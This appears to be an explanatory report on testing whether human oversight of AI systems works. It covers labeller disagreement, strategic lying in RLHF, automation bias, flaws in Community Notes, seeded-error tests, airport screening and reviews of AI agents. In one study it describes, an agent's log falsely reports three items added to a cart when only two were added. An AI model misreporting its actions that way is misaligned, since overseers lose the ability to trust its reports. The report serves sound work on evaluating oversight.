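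Suppose a fifth of the site's labellers recognise a certain phrase as a coded threat and always mark posts containing it "harmful", while everyone else marks them "harmless". The site sends each such post to five labellers chosen at random. On average, 20% of the individual votes are "harmful", but a majority vote gives that label to only 5.8% of the posts. If the site then drops every post on which fewer than four labellers agreed, it loses about a quarter of the posts, and only 0.9% of the rest are labelled "harmful".

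Agreement on the remaining posts would look excellent, and a model trained on them would learn that the phrase is harmless. But the minority may understand the phrase best, perhaps because it threatens them.

An auditor should therefore compare the discarded posts with the ones the site kept, and check who cast the dissenting votes. Random mistakes should be scattered across topics and people. If the same labellers dissent on the same phrase, and do so again in a retest, the site has probably filtered out an opinion. The site could instead train the model on the share of "harmful" votes, or send posts containing the phrase to people who know it.

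### Labellers who exaggerate

The 60 labellers who prefer notice A could make it win by lying. If 21 of them pretend to rank B last, B's average falls to 1.19 points and A wins with 1.2. The auditor might notice that B no longer beats C unanimously, but could not tell from the votes alone whether those 21 people were lying.

A worker paid by the task has little reason to bother, but people who care about the outcome, such as volunteers, customers or participants in a public consultation on AI rules, have more.

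*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers. The training method estimates what each labeller values and picks the answer with the highest total value. Suppose Labeller 1 cares only about warmth and Labeller 2 only about detail. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of warmth and no detail. If both labellers are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If Labeller 1 pretends to dislike detail as much as they like warmth, A's total falls to 0.5 and the method picks B, which Labeller 1 prefers.

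| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Labeller 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to Labeller 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Value that Labeller 1 reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The false report changes the winner from A to B. Labeller 1's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, Labeller 2 gets nothing, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

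With more labellers, a single liar can do much more damage. In the paper's worst case, one labeller claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The method then picks an answer that is almost worthless to everyone, and the liar gains very little.

The proposed remedy replaces the average with a median. For each labeller, the method estimates how much weight they give to each feature and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median weight for each feature and picks the chatbot behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If someone's weight for warmth is already above the median, claiming an even higher weight doesn't change the median.

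With exact weights, nobody could gain by lying. Because the method has to estimate the weights, a small incentive to lie remains. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller.

These guarantees require the strong assumptions that a labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that developers can adjust each feature independently, for instance by adding detail without losing warmth. Without an assumption of this kind, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that never rewards lying can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total for k labellers. Their proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one labeller or choose only between two fixed options.

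Even with the assumptions, honesty requires more comparisons from each labeller as the number of labellers grows. The bound on the method's error includes a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the site doubles the number of labellers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term from growing, so the total rises eightfold.

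A median can also ignore a minority's strong need. Suppose 80% of the college chatbot's users give grant information a weight of −0.1 because it mildly annoys them, and the 20% who need it give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.12, so a method based on averages would keep the information. The median is −0.1, so the remedy would cut it. The paper's guarantee depends on the median being close to the average, and here it isn't. The site's operators would have to decide whether they are more worried about people who exaggerate a need or people who really have one.

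### When labellers see the model's answer first

Showing labellers a model's suggestions can shift a whole panel's judgments at once. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "family and friends" as an influence on the decision to get vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

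One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The first saw them as plain text, the second as text with a disclosure that an AI had suggested them, and the third already highlighted on the form. Each person took part in only one condition. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
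|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. These workers felt more confident. Their failure rate on basic comprehension questions did not change significantly, so an ordinary attention check would not have detected the shift.

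The change could also lead a health department to draw quite different lessons about New Yorkers. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone said they had based their decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19, which moved that label from the rarest personal motivation to tied for second most common.

The F1 scores in the last row of the table measure how closely each model's labels match the workers' labels, which are taken as correct. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so its score rose by 0.32 because the workers' labels had moved closer to them. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 for the same reason.

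This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task was subjective, agreement among unaided workers was low to moderate, and the suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists might be harder to sway. But an answer key that a model has influenced is a poor way to measure that model, even if newer models make better suggestions.

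On the moderation site, an auditor should ask what each labeller saw before labelling a post, because seeing the same suggestion is another reason labellers make the same errors. The site could have people label a random sample of posts without suggestions, and use only that sample to score the model.

### Community Notes

Outsiders can rarely check how a company combines people's judgments. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is an exception. Volunteers write notes to correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), until 28 February 2022 a simple majority decided which notes appeared. Since then, a note has needed support from raters who usually disagree with each other.

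The algorithm works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fits this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so a shared viewpoint raises the prediction and opposed viewpoints lower it. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X's basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

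Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of +1 all call a note helpful, while only two of ten raters with a viewpoint of −1 do. The raw approval rate is 92%. Ignoring leniency and the penalties that hold the estimates down, the formula gives the note a general appeal of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0.4, because 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 matches the first group's approval rate and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 matches the second's. A note that 70% of each side found helpful would have a general appeal of 0.7 and rank higher, despite its lower approval rate.

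X publishes the notes, the ratings, each note's status and the code. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and matched 99.7% of the statuses that X had assigned. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that any registered user could download the data, although processing them required high-performance computers. But X keeps only the latest release online. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) used 212.9 million ratings from a June 2026 release. The release three weeks later had only 55.7 million usable ratings, so nobody can now repeat the full analysis from X's site. An auditor should save a copy of the data, especially since new ratings can remove a note that was already on display (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

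Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, 2026) used the public code to test how removing raters changes the results. About a fifth of raters supply 80% of the ratings. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) would no longer appear, so ten people have a lot of influence over what X displays. When the researchers removed the top 10,000 raters, the overlap between the old and new sets of notes rated unhelpful fell to 69%. They describe this group as about 0.007% of raters, but out of roughly 1.3 million raters it is closer to 0.8%. The study did not remove the same number of ratings at random, so part of the effect may come from having fewer ratings.

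Andreou and Sirivianos's comparison of language groups shows why an auditor should look for the cause of a raw difference. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% overall. Greek notes also attracted about half as many ratings, and notes with few ratings are rarely published. When the researchers adjusted for this, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. The shortage of Greek raters explains most of the gap, so recruiting more of them would help more than changing the formula. Of the ten language groups studied, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the adjustment.

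They also tested whether one scale is enough to describe a viewpoint. Adding a second scale cut the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third cut it by only 0.3%. The first seems to separate left from right, and they interpret the second, more tentatively, as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second scale to the formula would not get the more divisive notes published, because their estimated helpfulness is low with or without it. X would have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough to publish a note when raters still disagree on the second scale.

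Requiring agreement can also leave false claims uncorrected when one side believes them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that around the 2024 US election, 6.9% of election notes appeared, compared with 14.7% of all notes in that period. Elections in Britain, France and Germany showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Notes about scams, which annoy people of every political view, appeared 39% of the time. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a viral and plainly false claim that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Volunteers wrote fifty notes about it, but none reached the required agreement.

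Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set, because real ratings don't show which notes deserved to appear. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it failed to publish more than 40% in every scenario. If about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, none of those notes appeared. X's algorithm excludes raters who often disagree with the final outcome. This worked when there were few saboteurs, but the algorithm stopped identifying them once there were enough to change the outcomes. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness. The exact figures depend on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones.

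Excluding people for disagreeing may also change how honest raters behave. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that contributors with minority views increasingly rated notes the way the majority did. After X began judging raters by their agreement with the consensus, controversial posts also received fewer notes than other posts. Some of these contributors may have changed their minds, but the pattern would also fit people protecting their standing. Rerunning the algorithm under another rule would not recover any views they held back, because the public data contain only the ratings they submitted.

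## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

A reviewer usually decides alone, unlike the raters on Community Notes, so an auditor has no other decisions to compare with theirs. Most organisations have an override rate, the share of the system's outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, but that number alone is almost useless for judging a reviewer.

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

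| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong outputs | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Overrides of correct outputs | 10 of 950 | 35 of 950 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Errors left after review | 30 | 80 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they override. The last row assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it, as it does when the only choice is whether to remove a post. Reviewer A misses 20 errors and creates 10. Reviewer B misses 45 and creates 35, so the organisation would have made fewer mistakes with no reviewer than with B.

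Review reduces the number of errors only if the catch rate divided by the false override rate is greater than the number of correct outputs per wrong one. Here that number is 19, so A meets the condition with a ratio of 57 and B, at 2.7, does not. The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. If only 5 outputs in 1,000 were wrong and A's two rates stayed the same, A would catch 3 errors and create about 10.

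Emanuel and colleagues made a similar argument about doctors in JAMA, as the trade magazine Medical Economics reported in August 2026. They think that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, doctors who correct it will probably make the results worse. Whether a particular hospital's doctors do so depends on their two rates, which the hospital can measure, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does as much harm as 20 false overrides, A is still worth employing with the better system.

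### Sensitivity and willingness to override

A reviewer may have a low catch rate because they can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones, or because they can but hesitate to override the wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. The amount of suspicion follows one bell curve for wrong outputs and another for correct ones, and the two curves overlap. The reviewer overrides any output that arouses more suspicion than some threshold.

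Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A's sensitivity is 0.25 − (−2.31), or about 2.6. B's is −1.28 − (−1.79), or about 0.5. A reviewer who couldn't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all would score 0.

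Willingness to override depends on the threshold. A common measure, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.5, so B is more reluctant to override, even though their override rates are identical.

A reviewer's willingness to override can change while their sensitivity stays the same. If A accepted a false override rate of 5%, A's catch rate would rise to about 82%. But B would have to override 40% of all correct outputs to match A's current catch rate of 60%, so telling B to be stricter would cause many false overrides. B needs training or better evidence on screen, while A may only need different instructions.

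The formulas assume that the two curves have the same width. They also fail if a reviewer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. Analysts often avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count of overrides and 1 to each total.

Reviewers' willingness to flag an error also depends on how common errors are. People detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute this to a shift in how readily people respond. A reviewer of a very accurate system may therefore miss errors that they would have caught in a less accurate one.

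### Planting errors in a reviewer's queue

To calculate the catch rate, an auditor has to know which outputs were wrong. Specialists could recheck a random sample of approvals, but if 2% of approvals are mistaken, 500 rechecks will find only about ten mistakes. It is usually quicker to use seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that the auditor deliberately puts in the reviewer's queue. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) argues that executives who report human oversight as a safeguard should run this test and set thresholds for the results.

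On the moderation site, a seeded error would be a harmless post that the model appears to have flagged for removal. The best source is the model's past mistakes, shown with the original score and highlighted phrase, because errors invented for the test are likely to be too obvious. Some of these mistakes can come from removals that users successfully appealed. Appeals cover only the removals that users contested, so the site should also include mistakes that specialists found in random rechecks.

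The auditor can check whether the seeded errors are too easy by adapting a ratio from software security. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides a checker's miss rate on a system's own flaws by the checker's miss rate on flaws planted independently. If moderators miss 10% of the seeded errors, but rechecks show they miss 40% of the model's real errors, the ratio is 4 and the test greatly overstates how well they catch real errors.

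Like a labeller's test, this one also needs known-correct outputs, or a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

If seeded errors made up 1% of the queue, a reviewer who clears 400 posts a day would see four of them a day, or 100 in five working weeks. A higher frequency gives faster results but makes errors more common than in ordinary work, which may raise the catch rate during the test. The site could use 1% one month and 3% another to see how much the frequency affects the catch rate.

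Reviewers should know that the site runs tests, but not which items are tests. A repeated post or a telltale file name can reveal a test, as with known-answer items for labellers. A colleague who saw the same post earlier can also reveal it.

A seeded error must never take effect. If the site used a live post and the reviewer approved its removal, a real user would lose that post. The site should use copies instead, and its software should discard every decision reviewers make on them. It also has to keep the copies out of the training data, or the model will learn from the planted errors. For a hospital, putting false diagnoses into live patient records and relying on software to remove them would be a serious risk. It can replay old cases in a separate session, although doctors may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

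Feedback should explain the mistake. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The patients' results showed that they were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. Similarly, a moderator who sees only that more appeals are succeeding may not work out which removals were wrong, or why.

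Small tests are as imprecise for reviewers as for labellers. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from about 70% to 97%. The site can get useful results sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, but it will then learn only whether the review process works, not which reviewers are good at catching errors.

### Threat Image Projection at airports

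Airports have run seeded-error tests for decades. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into typically 1–4% of the X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was inserted. If it was, the screener inspects the X-ray again without the inserted image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of the inserted threats must do extra training.

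Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million TIP events involving 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many events it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. In this study, reliability means the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability:

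r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 events gave a reliability of 0.7 in the earlier years, so 200 would give about 0.82. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory training.

The test became less reliable as screeners' scores rose. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.9 required 357 events per screener. In the last six months it required 728, and no screener had seen that many. By then, most screeners were detecting nearly everything, so their scores differed little. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images in the library, and the data don't show which. In either case, the airport would need harder images.

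TIP scores predict performance with real objects. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 46% better odds of finding the item, which means a detection rate of about 85% compared with the average of 79% in these tests. Screeners detected a smaller share of items in the covert tests than in TIP, so a screener who detects 90% of inserted threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation between TIP and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

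One reason for the gap is that some images look fake. In the 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images. Based on their ratings, 34% of the images were unrealistic, including 65% of those showing loose items in a tray and 8% of those showing a bag. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

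In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then measured how much this helped screeners by showing the images, with and without the inserted threat, to 83 other screeners. Detection was about 6.5 percentage points higher when the threat sat at an odd angle to everything around it, but threats that appeared to pass through other objects were no easier to detect. Only about one image in six had an alignment problem, so fixing them all would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. On a moderation site, the equivalent problem would be a seeded post whose date or formatting doesn't match the rest of the queue.

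It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats, a question Maguire and Dunn included in an early test plan for the US aviation authority. There are good reasons to expect that it does, since TIP makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. But all the screeners in the data that Buser and colleagues analysed worked with TIP, so there was no comparison group.

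Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners only ever see TIP's fictional threats, they may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it inserted nothing. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well.

The standard form of TIP also doesn't measure false overrides. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, found that scores were more reliable for checked luggage, where the system showed complete stored images of bags. Staff can vet such images for realism in advance and mix in harmless bags to count false alarms.

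### Experiments in which the AI gave wrong answers

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), an AI system got worse while doctors were using it. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

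The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors. Half of the participants also recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those unaided judgments did not fall significantly. They could still classify the sounds, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

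At the start, the participants were 81% accurate and the AI was 90% accurate, so the participants were also overriding the AI when it was right. Review therefore lowered accuracy when the system was working well. It raised accuracy when the system was failing, but not to the level the doctors reached on their own.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 as its accuracy dropped from 90% to zero. The participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner, which suggests that some of them blamed themselves for their disagreements with the AI.

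Real failures are usually less abrupt, and doctors normally have a patient in front of them. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different sound. They intended the mismatch as an extra warning that the system was malfunctioning, but it may have confused people instead. Some of the errors on those recordings may therefore have had little to do with the AI's advice.

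Experienced reviewers seem to catch more of a system's errors, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a medical product, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often they get it.

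A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI may have made it independently, because some cases mislead both people and AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In a comparison group, the AI ran in the background and doctors never saw its suggestions, yet they made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The 17-point difference is a better estimate of automation bias than the 57% figure, but it wasn't statistically significant.

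An auditor can copy this design by hiding the model's recommendation on a random sample of seeded errors. If moderators miss 40% of the errors when they see the recommendation and 35% when they don't, most of the misses are due to the difficulty of the posts.

A survey of how much reviewers trust a system can't replace this kind of test. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study mainly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. It also cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind, so over-reliance isn't universal.

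### Checking the work of AI agents

Reviewing an AI agent is harder than reviewing a single answer, because a mistake can occur at any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

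In the first study, people used the agent for three tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In an easier task, ordering a pizza, one participant accepted a log entry that listed three items as added to the cart, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

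The researchers then tried other ways to present the agent's work. Reviewers found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Reviewers found the most errors with a display of the task's requirements.

In the last study, a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their decisions were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, an organisation that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the new interface a clear success.

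### A study in which reviewers caught most of the mistakes

The most encouraging evidence comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment, but it must first check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that judges whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students, some with the assistant and some without it, reviewed 12 cases each.

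The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than unassisted students. The assistant's accuracy ranged from 87% to 98% across seven requirements, so roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. The assisted students corrected most of these errors. Unassisted students tended to do slightly better on the same items, so there was some over-reliance, but the help from correct recommendations outweighed it. The assisted students were also more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, although those differences weren't shown to be significant.

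Several features of the study may explain why these reviewers did better than the doctors. A student could check a payment date against the quoted sentence in seconds, whereas a doctor who doubted the AI could only listen to the heart again. The students also had 80 minutes of training, a checklist, and up to ten minutes per case, while court attorneys spend about four minutes. The study didn't test these features separately, so it can't show which mattered.

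The study also included few defective cases. Assisted students rejected 94% of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, compared with 61% for unassisted students. Of the 19 cases with address problems, assisted students rejected 63% and unassisted students 68%, a difference of one case.

The court's own record shows that review without AI can fail too. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court had granted all six.

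### What the remedies achieved

The best-known remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. This is meant to help them weigh the answer rather than start from it. Another remedy is to show reviewers the evidence the AI found but not its conclusion.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested the second idea at Google DeepMind. Online workers checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. The researchers compared nine versions of help from a fact-checking AI with no help, using a separate group of about 70 people for each. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checking AI had low confidence.

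In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of questions, including ones involving science problems, long documents and attempts to deceive. For the questions the AI was least sure about, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Schlicker and colleagues | With the AI always wrong, doctors caught 52% of errors, against 65% for those who saw its answer first |
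| Show evidence without a verdict | Jain and colleagues | Accuracy was 79.3% when the AI was right (71.3% without help) and 64.0% when it was wrong (61.5% without help) |
| Show evidence, reasoning and a verdict | Jain and colleagues | Accuracy was 86% when the AI was right, but significantly worse than without help when it was wrong |
| Show a verdict with quoted sources | Worledge and colleagues | Accuracy rose by 5.3 points overall, and reviewers corrected most AI mistakes |
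| Show the AI's two likeliest answers | Xu and colleagues | Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right; a 5.3-point rise when it was wrong was not significant |
| List requirements and assumptions | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Reviewers found errors faster, with little change in accuracy |
| Combine several separate judgments | Jain and colleagues | The majority was right 84.5% of the time, against 75.1% for individuals |

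Judging first did not help the doctors and may not have hurt them. The group that judged first did 12.5 points worse on the last ten recordings, but each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it, so a large benefit is unlikely.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians also diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the results were much better. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. The study doesn't show that the order helped, because every clinician made a diagnosis first. The AI's recommendations were good, and clinicians who switched to them were right 95.9% of the time.

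Recording the first judgment is still useful to an auditor because it shows what the reviewer would have decided alone. In the ear study, 33 of the 46 spoiled diagnoses had originally matched the AI's recommendation. The AI's advice was correct in those cases, so bad advice can't explain the errors. Without the first judgments, an auditor might have mistaken them for automation bias. The moderation site could ask for a first judgment on a random 5% of posts to avoid slowing down the rest.

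Showing evidence without a verdict has better support. It was the only one of the nine versions that significantly improved overall accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The full output helped more when the AI was right, but those gains disappeared when it was wrong. The two results also suggest that the court assistant may have worked despite giving a verdict because its quotations made the verdict easy to check.

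The benefit didn't last. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment after the workers had become more practised and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence alone no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and showing evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score together now reduced it. An organisation that tests its review screen only once, with new staff, may therefore be using the wrong design a year later.

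### Adding a second reviewer

If two people like Reviewer A check every output separately, and each misses 40% of the errors, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them if their misses are independent. But some errors are hard for everyone, which raises that share. Suppose half the errors are crude and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each misses 70%. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but both miss (0.1² + 0.7²) / 2 = 25%. Ghanem's general formula for the share both miss is the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the same errors are difficult for both.

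The rule for settling disagreements matters just as much. The table compares three rules on the original 1,000 outputs, assuming that reviewers make false overrides independently.

| Rule | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if subtle errors are hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 30 | 30 |
| Override if either of two reviewers objects | 28 | 32 |
| Let a third reviewer settle disagreements | 18 | 21 |

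Letting either reviewer override the system catches more errors but nearly doubles the false overrides, so paying a second reviewer adds almost no net benefit. Sending disagreements to a third reviewer works much better, and if the first two miss errors independently, the third sees only about 44 of the 1,000 outputs. Letting either reviewer override may still be the right rule if a missed error is far worse than a false override.

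All of this requires reviewers to work separately. A second reviewer who sees "approved by Reviewer A" may defer to A, just as A may defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues combined the judgments of workers who worked separately, but they usually had about six workers per sentence, so adding a single reviewer would help less than they found. The site can also use Ghanem's ratio to choose the second reviewer, since someone who misses the same seeded errors as A adds little.

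An AI system can provide the second check. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), AI assistance improved emergency specialists' results on subtle cases of collapsed lung by 42.6 percentage points. The paper warns that junior doctors may gain most from correct alerts but also suffer most from incorrect ones.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

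Extra reviewers are expensive, so organisations often reserve review for the AI's low-confidence outputs. Jain and colleagues found that this worked for checking facts. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When workers decided the 280 low-confidence sentences by majority vote, accuracy rose to 89.3% if they worked unaided and 91.3% if they could see the AI's evidence.

Xu and colleagues got much less from the same approach. Their AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of questions correctly, and adding human answers raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have reached only about 78%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to where people could help.

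Two systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records. Two of the agents were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's.

An auditor should calculate the catch rate for the whole system as well as for the cases that reach a reviewer. In the fact-checking study, the AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were in the doubtful sentences that went to reviewers. Even perfect reviewers would have caught just 47% of the errors, because nobody looked at the other 125.

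## How to recognise symbolic oversight

A reviewer who spots an error must be able to act on it. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch publication from the EU's data protection supervisor.

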